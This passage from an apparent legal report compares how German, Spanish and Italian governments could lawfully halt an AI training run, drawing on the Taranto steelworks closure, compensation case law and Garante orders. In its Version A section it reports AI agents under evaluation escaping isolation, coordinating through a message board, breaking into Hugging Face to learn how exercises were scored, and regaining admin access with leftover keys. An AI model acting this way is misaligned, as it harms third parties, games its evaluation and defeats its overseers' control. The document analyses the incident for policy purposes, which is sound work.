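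The cabinet approved the second decree-law on 13 October, after production had already stopped. Di Giacomo (2026) had reported in *Ex Ilva, Taranto si ferma, poi toccherà a Genova e Novi Ligure* that the hot area would suspend activity from 9 October. The remaining question was whether the commissioners could keep the idle plants warm.

Coke ovens and the stoves that heat the air for a blast furnace are lined with special brick that can crack if it cools down. Restarting them may then be very expensive or impossible. The companies could therefore have lost the plant even if they had won in the Court of Cassation.

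Article 4 of the decree-law allowed the commissioners to keep heating four groups of coke ovens and the stoves of blast furnaces 1, 2 and 4, according to il Giornale's *Ilva, ecco il piano. 9.200 addetti in Cig* (2026). The permission lasted until the Court of Cassation ruled. The court's hearing date was 20 October, which the newspaper mistakenly gave as the date of the ruling. According to Pace, the heating had to end by 15 December even if the court had not yet ruled.

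The government used a decree-law much more modestly than in 2012. It preserved the plant in case the companies won, but did not authorise anyone to make steel. A month earlier, however, the appeal court had refused to suspend its order for the same period. The decree can be seen as a reasonable way to protect the right to appeal, or as the cabinet giving the companies part of what the judges had denied them. Its short time limit favours the first interpretation.

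The decree gained very little time. The court ruled one day after the appeal court's deadline of 28 October, and the last plants were off nine days after it. If the court had taken longer, the commissioners could have kept heating for almost seven weeks past the deadline.

### The case for keeping the plant open

il Giornale reported that the halt would put 9,200 Acciaierie d'Italia employees on full furlough and leave another 4,200 workers at contractors needing income support. In September, 2,500 contractor workers had already been at risk of dismissal, and their employers had agreed to wait only until the appeal court decided whether to suspend its order. Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, approvato decreto per assicurare continuità impianti* quotes the industry minister, Adolfo Urso, as saying in August that the order was legitimate but could become a "social and productive bomb" for the area.

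The workers began a 24-hour strike on Monday 12 October and extended it by 48 hours. Teleborsa's *ex Ilva, Governo vara il decreto con tutele per lavoro e impianti* (2026) describes roadblocks on two main roads that paralysed freight traffic in Taranto and threatened to stop the nearby Eni refinery, which was running short of technical gases and chemicals. A government planning to stop a large plant has to expect similar effects on businesses unconnected to the danger.

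The October decree-law contained most of the government's answer. It provided income support from 1 October 2026 to 30 June 2027 for both groups of workers. The government also planned:

- subsidies of 20,000 euros per person for other companies that hired about 1,500 former steelworkers;
- money to employ up to about 3,700 people on work of public benefit in 2027;
- a faster procedure for new investment on roughly 100 hectares of former Ilva land.

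The labour minister put the total at 187 million euros. The unions asked for work instead of furlough. They wanted the commissioners to buy steel slabs and coils elsewhere so that the cold-processing lines in Taranto, Genoa, Novi Ligure and Racconigi could keep running.

Ferdinando Uliano, who leads the metalworkers' union Fim, made the best argument for a different order. In Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma stop* (2026), he says the union had expected a less drastic measure, with a defined period for replacing the blast furnaces with electric ones. An immediate halt leaves a gap of years in which the works earns little and loses customers and skilled staff. If the electric furnaces are never built, the town loses the jobs permanently.

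However, Italy had tried something like this since 2012. Governments had set clean-up deadlines and then postponed them, and the EU Court had now prohibited further extensions of that kind. A union leader in 2026 could reasonably answer that the workers had not caused those delays. That is a strong argument for supporting the workers generously, but a weaker one for exposing people living nearby to the same dangers for longer.

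Stopping Taranto affected steel supply elsewhere in Italy, because it was the country's last works making steel from iron ore and its coils supplied the group's northern plants. *Ex Ilva, a Taranto si spengono gli altiforni* (Petroni, 2026) describes the north as left without steel. This overstates the problem if it refers to the whole market, because most Italian steel comes from electric furnaces elsewhere, and Taranto's output had fallen to about two million tonnes in 2024, roughly a quarter of its 2012 level. The northern plants can also process imported slabs and coils, as the unions proposed. The loss therefore consists mainly of higher costs and greater dependence on imports.

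All of this was legally relevant. Under judgment 85/2013, jobs are a constitutional interest that can justify keeping a dangerous plant open for a time, and in 2023 the legislature wrote employment into the rule on seized plants. But jobs carried less weight as the years passed and the dangers remained.

### Switching off the hot area

To stop a blast furnace safely, workers have to drain the molten iron and clear flammable gas from the pipes. Other parts of the works may depend on that gas for heat or power. The appeal court had allowed ninety days for the whole shutdown.

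The commissioners used about ten weeks of that period before they suspended production on 9 October. The plants then stood hot but idle for more than three weeks. According to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva Taranto, iniziato spegnimento altiforni dell'area a caldo* (2026), the company told the unions that on the morning of 3 November a contractor, Liz Italia, began turning off the burners that had kept the furnace stoves warm. Quero (2026), in *Siderurgico di Taranto*, reported on 6 November that the hot area was completely off. This last step took only about four days because the dangerous part of the work was already over.

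Il Post's *Sono iniziate le operazioni di spegnimento degli altiforni dell'ex ILVA di Taranto* (2026) says that one of the three usable blast furnaces kept producing iron until the switch-off began. This conflicts with the suspension of 9 October and with the decree-law's list, which includes the stoves of all three furnaces.

A stop order for a plant like this should therefore give separate dates for ending production, making the plant safe and letting it cool. Ending production removes most of the pollution and can usually be reversed. Letting the plant cool may destroy its value, so a court is most likely to demand a good reason for that step. The companies' 2021 argument that a sudden stop would cause irreparable harm was weaker against an order that gave them three months.

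Parts of the works can still operate. On 3 November the plan was to restart the rolling mill, which turns slabs into strip, and run it until 14 December, then again for about a month from January. The unions insisted that the government keep the commitments it had made on 27 October, and called for public money to build electric furnaces and a plant to supply them with iron. In September the government had said it might take a stake if somebody presented a credible industrial plan. At that point the Indian group Jindal had made the only offer for the whole business, and an Italian consortium was interested in the cold-processing plants.

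Il Post says the Cassation ruling in effect closes the entire steelworks, while Pagella Politica stresses that the closure is not final. Pagella Politica is legally correct, because the companies may produce again once they meet the appeal court's conditions. In practice, they would have to remove the asbestos, pay for the other work and restart ovens that have gone cold, while selling very little steel.

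## Naming one firm, facing court review and paying compensation

A government that stops one company's project has to explain why it chose that company. The pandemic closures seldom raised this problem because they covered every restaurant or every cinema, but a stop order against an AI project would probably name one company. The Milan court that stopped the Taranto steelworks did not have to explain why it had left other plants alone, because a civil court decides only the case that the claimants bring.

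### Statutes that single out one company

Of the three constitutions, only Germany's expressly bans single-case laws. Under Article 19(1) of the Basic Law, a statute that restricts a basic right must apply generally and not merely to one case. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule in its judgment on the nuclear phase-out (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). Parliament may not single out one of several similar cases for a special rule, but it may regulate a case that is the only one of its kind if objective reasons support the rule.

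The phase-out statute of 2011 passed this test because it covered all the remaining reactors. The court was stricter about how the statute treated them relative to each other. The Krümmel reactor belonged to a type with a statistically higher number of reportable events, but the judges held that this did not justify treating its owners so much worse than their competitors when nobody had found a specific fault in the reactor itself. A statute that halted one company's training run while rivals trained similar models would face the same objection.

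It is safer to draft such a statute by describing the danger. Parliament could forbid any training run above a certain size, or any model that fails a specified test, even if only one company currently meets the description. A court would ask whether the rule could apply to other companies later. If parliament had set the threshold so that only one company could ever meet it, the statute would be a disguised single-case law.

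Spain's limits on single-case laws come from case law that began with Rumasa, a holding company that owned banks and hundreds of other firms. The government expropriated it by decree-law in February 1983. The Constitutional Court upheld that decree-law and, in judgment 166/1986, the statute that replaced it. The court said parliament should pass single-case laws only in exceptional situations that are too important and complex for the administration's normal tools. The facts must make the case singular, and the measure must be reasonable and proportionate.

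The court added that such laws may not restrict the exercise of fundamental rights. Rumasa's owners still lost their property, so this protection evidently does not cover every constitutional right. A company probably could not rely on freedom of enterprise either, but it might be able to rely on freedom of scientific and technical creation.

A Spanish statute against one company is also open to challenge if the administration could have taken the same measure itself. In judgment 203/2013 the Constitutional Court annulled a regional law approving a single development near Soria, because the administration could have approved it under ordinary planning law and the use of a statute prevented the ordinary courts from reviewing the decision.

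Italian lawyers call statutes of this kind measure-laws (leggi-provvedimento). The Constitutional Court allows them but reviews them strictly, because parliament could use them to treat particular people arbitrarily. Its most useful ruling for a stop order followed the collapse of the Morandi bridge in Genoa, which killed 43 people in August 2018. A decree-law barred the motorway operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, from rebuilding the bridge and required it to pay for the work. The regional administrative court of Liguria suspected that parliament had punished the company before establishing that it was responsible.

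In judgment 168/2020 the Corte costituzionale upheld the exclusion and rejected the Ligurian judges' view that parliament must justify a measure-law as an official must justify an order. A good preamble helps, but the court itself looks for interests that can support the measure. Here it found two main ones. The motorway had to reopen quickly, and the scale of the disaster and the first official inquiries had raised doubts about the company's reliability. The court did not rule on the payments because the Ligurian judges had not made clear whether they considered the payments final or an advance that the company might recover.

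So an Italian government can act against a named company on serious doubts, before anyone has proved fault. That would help a cabinet that had worrying test results about one AI model. But Autostrade lost a construction job and kept its motorways, whereas a halt could end an AI company's only business. The bridge had also fallen by then, so the danger was harder to dispute than a forecast would be.

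An administrative order avoids most of these difficulties. Article 19(1) restricts what parliament may enact, and an official who applies a general statute to one plant is using the statute as intended. The principle of equal treatment still applies, so the official should be able to explain why similar sites stay open. A plan to deal with the most dangerous site first is usually a sufficient reason.

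A Spanish decree declaring a state of alarm lacks this advantage because it has the rank of a statute. The 2010 decree on air traffic control is little help as a precedent, because the one employer it covered was a public body. A cabinet that wants to halt one private company could put only a criterion in the decree and let a minister name the company in an order.

### Which court hears the case, and how soon

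| Country | Challenge to an administrative order | Fastest interim decision | Challenge to a measure with the force of statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Administrative court | No fixed period; the court can freeze enforcement within hours while it considers the case | Constitutional complaint by the company itself |
| Spain | Administrative courts; the Supreme Court for cabinet decisions | Two days, without hearing the government first | Constitutional Court, which the company cannot approach directly |
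| Italy | Regional administrative court (TAR) | A single judge can decide before any hearing, even on the same day | Constitutional Court, if a judge refers the question |

In a model answer for law students based on the nuclear moratorium, Durner (2012) treats a minister's letter telling one operator to switch off its reactor as an administrative act, which the operator can ask an administrative court to annul. A government cannot avoid this review by calling its order a request if the letter in fact requires the company to stop.

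At the interim stage, German judges weigh the company's chances of winning against the harm that granting or refusing interim relief would do in the meantime. Courts in Spain and Italy also consider whether waiting would cause irreparable damage. If hospitals are already under attack, the government should normally win this stage. The outcome is less certain in Version B of the test case, because the court can see the company's losses at once but has only a forecast of the harm the government wants to prevent. The government therefore needs its evidence ready on the day it signs the order.

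A measure with the force of statute is harder to suspend. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has noted that German administrative courts usually cannot protect anyone against a statute itself. The company has to file a constitutional complaint, and the Constitutional Court rarely suspends a statute while the complaint is pending. Its main ruling on the federal emergency brake came months after the restrictions had expired.

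Companies controlled by the German state cannot file such a complaint, because German courts do not let them invoke basic rights such as property. In 2016 the Bundesverfassungsgericht made an exception for Vattenfall's German subsidiary, which belonged to the Swedish state, because it traded like any private firm and would otherwise have had no remedy against the statute. The judges relied on the Basic Law's openness to European law, so a company owned by a government outside the EU could not count on the same treatment. The site's operator in version C might therefore have no constitutional claim.

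Spain gives a company the least direct protection. As the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1588/2023* (2023) explains, the ordinary courts leave alarm decrees to the Constitutional Court because the government adopts them in its constitutional relationship with Congress. Only certain public bodies and politicians, including a group of fifty deputies or senators, can challenge such a decree there, and their challenge does not suspend it. A company cannot use an individual complaint to that court to defend its freedom of enterprise. Its best chance is to challenge an official act that applies the decree, such as the occupation of its premises, and persuade the judge to refer the question of the decree's constitutionality to the Constitutional Court.

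The Genoa case shows how long a referral to the Constitutional Court can take. Autostrade challenged the reconstruction commissioner's acts of December 2018. The Ligurian court referred its questions on 6 December 2019, and the Constitutional Court ruled in July 2020, a week before the new bridge opened. An Italian judge who refers a question can suspend the acts that apply the decree-law until the Constitutional Court rules, but if the decree-law halts the company directly, there may be no such act to suspend.

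A government could therefore gain months by writing the halt into a decree-law or alarm decree. But it would then have to justify singling out one company in a statute, and parliament would get to debate the measure. An order under existing law is easier to defend as an individual decision, although a judge may examine it within days.

### The European Convention and EU law

The European Convention on Human Rights binds all three countries, and Article 1 of its first protocol protects the possessions of companies as well as people. A temporary halt would normally count as control of the use of property. The state may impose such control in the general interest if it has a legal basis and strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. Whether the state pays compensation is one factor in that balance. Future income does not count as a possession until the company has earned it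 or has an enforceable claim to it, so the profits a company might have made from a model are poorly protected.

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state depart from some of its obligations, including the protection of property, in war or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation. The state may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Germany, Spain and Italy did not use Article 15 during the pandemic, although they closed much of their economies. A government stopping one company would have even less reason to use it, since the property clause already allows restrictions in the general interest. It would also struggle to show that one unfinished model threatened the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights is unlikely to affect the halt, because the company must normally exhaust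 domestic remedies first.

Under EU law, the government must also justify the halt if it hinders trade between member states, for example because the company sells its services abroad or has an owner in another member state. Public policy, public security and health are accepted grounds, but the government must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat and go no further than necessary. In the Omega case, the Court of Justice accepted Bonn's ban in 2004 even though the game was lawful in Britain, where the equipment came from. The EU's AI Act leaves enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models to the European Commission, so a national order against an AI project is safer if it addresses a danger that those rules do not cover, such as an attack in progress, or if it protects national security, which remains the member states' responsibility. A sufficiently serious breach of EU law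 can also make the state liable for the company's losses.

### Why most businesses closed in 2020 received no compensation

A German hotel and restaurant owner brought the leading case. His business in Brandenburg was closed to the public from 23 March to 7 April 2020, although nobody there had caught COVID-19. He had received 60,000 euros in emergency aid and sued the state for another 27,017.28 euros. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), rejected the claim in *Urteil III ZR 79/21* (2022).

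The judges gave two main reasons. First, the Infection Protection Act compensates only certain people, such as suspected carriers whom the authorities individually ban from working. For lawful measures against a disease, that list is complete, so claimants cannot rely on general police law instead. Second, German courts let owners claim for an exceptional loss from a lawful public measure, but they developed this claim for individual cases. Compensating closed businesses across the country would cost so much that only parliament could decide to do it. In a hairdresser's case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2023) confirmed this and added that in a pandemic the state may have to limit itself to its core duty of protecting the population.

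Spain's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a series of rulings in autumn 2023. *El Supremo rechaza la responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por las restricciones* (Lara, 2023) reported the first in October. In judgment 1588/2023, the coach company Arosa Bús sought 205,324.02 euros for profits lost during the first state of alarm. It relied on Article 3.2 of the Organic Law, which entitles people to compensation for harm from emergency measures if the cause is not attributable to them. The company argued that this created a special scheme under which the state had to pay for any such harm.

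The Tribunal Supremo disagreed because compensation under the same sentence follows "the laws", which the court took to mean the ordinary rules on public liability. Under these rules, a company can recover losses caused by a measure with the rank of statute if the measure itself provides for compensation, which the alarm decrees did not. A company may also recover if the Constitutional Court strikes the measure down, but only if it had already challenged the act that harmed it, argued that the measure was unconstitutional on the ground the Constitutional Court later accepted, and lost in a final judgment. The partial annulment of the lockdown decree in judgment 148/2021 did not help Arosa Bús, since the Constitutional Court had said that its ruling would not by itself support claims.

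Arosa Bús also argued that coach operators had made a special sacrifice. The judges replied that the restrictions had affected many sectors, and that any law burdens some people more than others. They thought public aid was the right remedy for those who had suffered most.

Italy relied on aid as well. Decree-Law 34/2020 offered grants to businesses with annual revenue of up to five million euros whose turnover in April 2020 had fallen by more than a third from a year earlier. The grants covered 10 to 20 per cent of that fall, subject to a small minimum. Parliament chose to make these payments, and a serious AI developer would have been too big to qualify.

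### When the order hits one company

Much of the reasoning in these cases depends on how many businesses were affected. The Bundesgerichtshof distinguished closures that apply to everybody from an order that deliberately makes one person bear a burden for a danger they did not cause. That person is generally entitled to compensation under German police law. The landlord of the data centre might therefore have a claim, but the AI company would not if it caused the danger.

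Version B is harder, because the authorities may act lawfully on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. German courts have allowed compensation in such cases if the person affected was not responsible for the circumstances that raised the suspicion. A company would find that hard to show if its own test results had alarmed the evaluators. Compensation under police law also covers only part of lost profits, often no more than ordinary earnings.

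In Spain, the Tribunal Supremo left open whether a truly singular sacrifice can ever justify compensation for a lawful measure of this rank. A decree against one data centre would make a much stronger case for compensation than the coach company's. The state is more likely to have to pay if it takes over property, since Spanish expropriation law compensates owners whose goods the authorities requisition in an emergency. Occupying a company, which a Spanish government would probably have to do to halt it, may therefore cost more than a simple ban. But Article 3.2 denies compensation to those who brought the measure on themselves, which would rule out a company whose agents were attacking hospitals.

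The government can also cite the Tribunal Supremo, which said that when scientists are uncertain about a danger to health, reasonable and proportionate precautions do not make the state liable, even if they later prove unnecessary. It is an open question whether a court would extend this to a danger from software.

Italy has no general right to compensation for a lawful, temporary limit on a business, but a decree-law can create one. The cabinet did this in March 2020, when it let the authorities requisition medical supplies and other goods. For each month of use, the owner received a sixtieth of the item's value. If a similar formula were applied to servers, their owner would receive some compensation for the hardware but none for the delay to the model.

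Germany's nuclear phase-out shows when a lawful policy can still create a duty to pay. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, because expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else. A ban that merely makes property useless can stand without compensation, but parliament must sometimes soften it. In 2011 it should have done so in two situations:

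- Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce large parts of the electricity that a 2002 statute had promised them. The shortfall was roughly eight and a half years' output from one reactor.
- Some operators had invested in their plants because parliament had extended the reactors' operating lives in October 2010. They could rely on that decision until 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry sent out its letter on the moratorium.

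Parliament did not have to pay the full value, and could have let the plants run longer instead. The federal environment ministry drafted a compensation law, but the Constitutional Court found the resulting statute inadequate in September 2020, according to a Bundestag paper. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four nuclear operators about 2.4 billion euros. A company that had built a data centre because a government had promised years of support could make a similar argument about wasted investment. The same judgment suggests that an early official warning would limit the claim.

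### How EnBW lost its claim for an unlawful shutdown

RWE's court victories over the March 2011 moratorium encouraged another operator, EnBW, to claim compensation in December 2014. EnBW sued the Federation and the state of Baden-Württemberg. It claimed 261 million euros for two reactors, Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1 (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*).

The regional court in Bonn dismissed the claim on 6 April 2016. According to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016), the court held that EnBW should have immediately used every available legal remedy against the shutdown. The company doubted at the time that the order was lawful. But Enerdata's *German court dismesses EnBW's claims over 2011 nuclear plant closure* reports that it had said it would not contest the policy in court.

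The ruling follows from a rule of German liability law that denies compensation for damage the claimant could have prevented by going to court. Without this rule, a firm could let its losses grow and claim compensation for them years later, though the rule seems harsh on a company that cooperated in a crisis. RWE had sued within two weeks, so its claim was stronger. It later dropped the claim in a wider settlement with the government over nuclear waste, and no court decided how much the unlawful shutdown of Biblis had cost.

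### A halt that costs three million euros a day

Suppose that a stop order costs the AI company three million euros a day after deducting what it saves on electricity and other expenses. This is an assumption, but not an extravagant one, since EnBW's claim works out at just under that amount per day for its two reactors. The loss would be:

- 45 million euros after 15 days, the initial term of a Spanish state of alarm;
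- 180 million euros after 60 days, the deadline for converting an Italian decree-law;
- 270 million euros after 90 days, about as long as the German moratorium.

| Country | Who bears the loss if the order is lawful | Who bears it if the order is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The company, if it is responsible for the danger. If it is not, the state pays part of the loss. | The state, if officials were at fault and the company went to court at once. Some states' police laws do not require fault. |
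| Spain | The company, unless the decree provides compensation or a court accepts that the sacrifice was singular. The state pays for property it requisitions. | The state, for an administrative order that caused harm the company had no duty to bear. For an alarm decree, the company, unless it meets the conditions in judgment 1588/2023. |
| Italy | The company, unless the decree-law grants an indemnity. | The authority that issued an administrative order, if it was at fault. If only the decree-law was unconstitutional, probably the company. |

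A company that delays or fails to challenge an order can lose most or all of its compensation. If an urgent application in Germany would have lifted an unlawful order after ten days, a company that never applied could recover at most 30 million euros of its 270 million. Italian administrative courts also deduct losses that a claimant could have avoided by using the available remedies. In Spain, a company that accepts an administrative order without challenging it may lose any later claim based on an unconstitutional decree.

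If the Italian decree-law lapses after 60 days, the company will already have lost 180 million euros. Unless parliament passes a law to settle the consequences, the company would have to sue over an order that was valid when officials enforced it, and could not be sure of winning.

A government lawyer should therefore record the likely cost and the date of the next review in the file before the minister signs the order. Shortening a halt from 90 days to 15 reduces the possible compensation claim by 225 million euros. If the order is meant only to allow an examination of the model, this reduction is also a strong reason to have the examiners ready on the first day.

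## Applying the law to the test case in each country

All three governments can lawfully stop the AI company in versions A and C of the test case if they can prove the facts. They differ in version B, in which nothing has happened yet. Italy has a usable basis for a halt and Spain probably has one, but Germany can justify only a short halt while experts examine the model.

The times in the table are estimates. They assume that officials already know which site to stop and have their evidence ready.

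| Case | Best legal basis | Trigger met? | Who signs | Shortest realistic time | First expiry | Likeliest ground of annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany A | General police clause | Yes | Local police or public-order authority | Hours | No fixed date; ends with the danger | Order goes further than the danger |
| Germany B | General police clause, on a suspected danger | Doubtful | Same authority, after a hearing | 2 to 3 days | End of the examination | Too few facts about this model |
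| Germany C | General police clause | Yes | Same authority; federal instructions possible in a state of defence | Hours | No fixed date; ends with the danger | Weak proof that the foreign state uses the site |
| Spain A | State of alarm, with occupation of the site | Yes, once services are disrupted | Cabinet decides, King signs | Under a day | 15 days | Ordinary powers were sufficient |
| Spain B | Decree-law | Probably | Cabinet decides, King signs | 1 to 2 days | 30 days, unless Congress approves it | Affects rights that a decree-law may not affect |
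| Spain C | State of siege | Yes, if nothing else can end the attack | Congress declares it; a military authority gives the order | 1 to 2 days | Date set by Congress | A milder state was sufficient |
| Italy A | Decree-law | Yes | Cabinet adopts, President signs | Same day | 60 days, unless parliament converts it | Order goes further than the danger |
| Italy B | Decree-law | Probably | Cabinet adopts, President signs | 1 to 2 days | 60 days, unless parliament converts it | Halt disproportionate to an uncertain danger |
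| Italy C | Decree-law | Yes | Cabinet adopts, President signs | Same day | 60 days, unless parliament converts it | Weak proof that the foreign state uses the site |

### Version A: agents that are already breaking in

Something close to version A happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored.

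The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates that matter for a stop order:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.
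- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, informed Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved.
- **29 July:** OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same model family, which it had missed.

Identifying the source of an attack can take much longer than signing an order. No government could have sent OpenAI a well-founded order before 20 July, because OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week before that date.

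If an authority had acted on 20 July, the company could instead have objected that it had already stopped the evaluation. The mayor of Taranto lost partly because the steelworks' operator had already dealt with the faults. But OpenAI missed the saved version until 29 July, which suggests that an authority should check a company's claim to have stopped. An order against a single model might also have been too narrow, because on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model had regained administrator access to an internal system, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

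The July agents attacked an AI company, not hospitals or the electricity grid. The incident shows how quickly such a break-in can spread, but it does not prove that agents would cause deaths or a blackout.

**Germany.** The general police clause fits well, because the harm is already happening and the company is responsible for its agents regardless of fault. It does not matter that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, 2026). The authority can also order the landlord to disconnect the machines. The scope of the order is contested. The order should cover every machine on which the company runs these agents, but a ban on all the company's computing would be hard to defend if its other work is harmless.

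**Spain.** A state of alarm requires a serious disruption that has already occurred. If agents have entered a hospital's computers but the hospital still works normally, the government may have to rely on Article 7 bis of the civil-protection law to suspend the company's activities. That law covers imminent danger, but nobody has tested the article against a company that is the source of the danger.

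The government could first order a suspension under Article 7 bis and declare a state of alarm if that failed. The failure would be evidence that ordinary powers were insufficient. If the suspension worked, the government would have no lawful reason to declare a state of alarm. Under a state of alarm, officials should occupy the site and halt the project as part of the occupation.

**Italy.** A decree-law is the safest basis because the cabinet can write the halt into it directly. The Prime Minister's power to deactivate equipment under Decree-Law 105/2019 might be faster, but it may cover only equipment inside the networks under threat. A prefect could order a halt for the few hours before the decree-law is published.

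Prosecutors could also have the machines seized, as they did at Taranto. They would need to suspect a crime, and hacking offences normally require intent. It is unclear whose intent would count if agents broke into a hospital's computers without anyone asking them to. The case is easier once managers know about the break-ins and let them continue. But the government cannot order prosecutors to act, so it should not rely on a seizure.

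### Version B: a warning before any harm

Version B depends on two predictions. The evaluators predict that the finished model will be capable of causing mass harm. The government must also predict that somebody will use the model to cause such harm, or that the model's agents will cause it themselves, before anyone can prevent it. Test results may support the first prediction, but there may be very little evidence for the second.

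The three legal systems require different proof. Under German police law, harm must be sufficiently likely, but the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. A 2 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths could therefore count as a danger if the authority can explain where that figure comes from.

Spain's states of alarm and exception require a disruption that has already begun. A decree-law in Spain or Italy requires an urgent need to legislate. A cabinet can show that need with a credible warning and the date training will finish, even if it cannot prove that harm is likely. The halt must still be proportionate, so the quality of the forecast of harm matters when a court reviews the halt.

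#### The case for acting early

A later order may be useless, because somebody may have copied the finished model by then. The company loses money from a short halt but can resume from its last saved version.

The July incident also weakens the argument that a model is harmless until its developer releases it. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack, and agents had begun to misuse an internal system during training in May. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

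#### The case against

The company would argue that the incident at OpenAI does not prove its own model is dangerous, just as the 2011 accident in Japan did not prove that RWE's Biblis nuclear plant was. OpenAI had trained its model to be highly persistent and to work in groups, and had tested it without the safeguards it uses in public products. If the company had done none of this, the incident would be weak evidence that its model is dangerous.

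As a milder measure, the company could also offer to continue training with the data centre disconnected from the internet, and promise not to release or copy the model before the evaluators had finished. This is technically possible, since OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment after the attack. The government would reply that OpenAI's agents had escaped through a service inside a supposedly isolated network. That escape is a reason to inspect the isolation carefully, but it does not show that isolation cannot work.

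An indefinite halt would be hardest to defend. No test can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a company that had to prove this could never restart. A two-week halt to test the latest saved version would be much easier to justify, especially if the evaluators can explain why training has to stop while they test.

#### What each government could do

**Germany.** The authority could order a short halt if results from this model suggest a specific danger, such as successful attacks on simulated power-grid controls. A general warning about powerful models would probably show only a residual risk, which the general police clause does not cover. The government should prepare a bill at the same time. If training has a month left, parliament has time to pass a general rule for all models above a certain level of capability, and courts are more likely to respect parliament's forecast than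 a local official's.

**Spain.** A narrow, temporary decree-law is the best option because none of the three emergency states fits. The company would argue that the decree-law "affects" constitutional rights. That argument should fail for freedom of enterprise if the halt is short. The outcome is harder to predict for the right to scientific and technical creation, because no court has settled whether that right covers commercial model training.

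**Italy.** The decree-law is unlikely to fail for lack of urgency. The Constitutional Court is more likely to find an indefinite halt disproportionate, or arbitrary because a competitor is training a similar model without interference. The cabinet's decree-law should therefore provide for an examination and set an end date.

### Version C: a foreign state using the site

An armed attack would probably lead Germany to declare a state of defence and might lead Spain to declare a state of siege. Either country would do so in response to the attack as a whole, not to close a data centre. The hardest task in dealing with the site itself is proving who is using it. A foreign owner or customer is not enough, so the government would need evidence such as payments, communications or captured commands.

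**Germany.** The police can close the site before the Bundestag votes, because supporting an armed attack endangers lives and public institutions. A state of defence would mainly help if the state authority refused to act, because it would allow the federal government to instruct that authority. To use the servers or the building, officials need another statute, such as the Federal Requisitioning Act.

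**Spain.** A state of siege is lawful only if nothing else can resolve the threat. That condition concerns the attack on Spain, so a company could not overturn the declaration merely by showing that the police could have closed its site. It could still argue that halting its project was not indispensable. If the attack had already caused a catastrophe or a breakdown of essential services, the government could declare a state of alarm within hours and occupy the site while Congress debated a state of siege.

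In Italy, the government can act without Parliament first declaring a state of war under Article 78. A single decree-law can halt the computation, order officials to secure the files and provide for compensation.

### Orders under data-protection law

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted against several AI services without an emergency declaration. It moved quickly against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, but both orders were about personal data.

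The Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order alone on 30 March 2023, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists inaccurate information about people and the lack of an age check among the reasons for the order.

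Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, rejected claims that the Garante had blocked the service. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy as a result of the order and offered to cooperate. The Garante then promised to suspend the limitation if OpenAI made the required changes by 30 April (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023)), and the service returned on 28 April.

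The lawyer Carlo Blengino, quoted by Benedetto (2023) on a mailing list, objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent to wait for the full panel. German courts look for the same kind of weakness when an authority skips a hearing. An agency that wants one person to sign an order should write down what would happen if it waited for the full panel.

The DeepSeek order followed on 30 January 2025, two days after the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot for information. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them (Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), but the Garante disagreed. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores but that people could still reach the service through its website. The order took effect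 as soon as the companies received it, but it covered only the DeepSeek service's processing of data about people in Italy (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)).

Neither order stopped the companies from training models. DeepSeek's model was also freely available to use and modify, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. Somebody in Milan who had downloaded it could keep running it without sending data to China.

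The same power could reach further in the test case, because the data centre is in the country. If the company were training on personal data without a legal basis, a data-protection authority in Germany, Spain or Italy could prohibit that processing, which might stop the run. But the authority would have to base its order on the misuse of data, not on the danger of the finished model. The company could avoid the order by training on data that identifies nobody. These authorities are also independent, so a minister could alert one but not tell it what to decide.

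### What the AI regulators can stop

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots and agents, from the general-purpose models they run on. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Neither has a clear power to stop a first training run.

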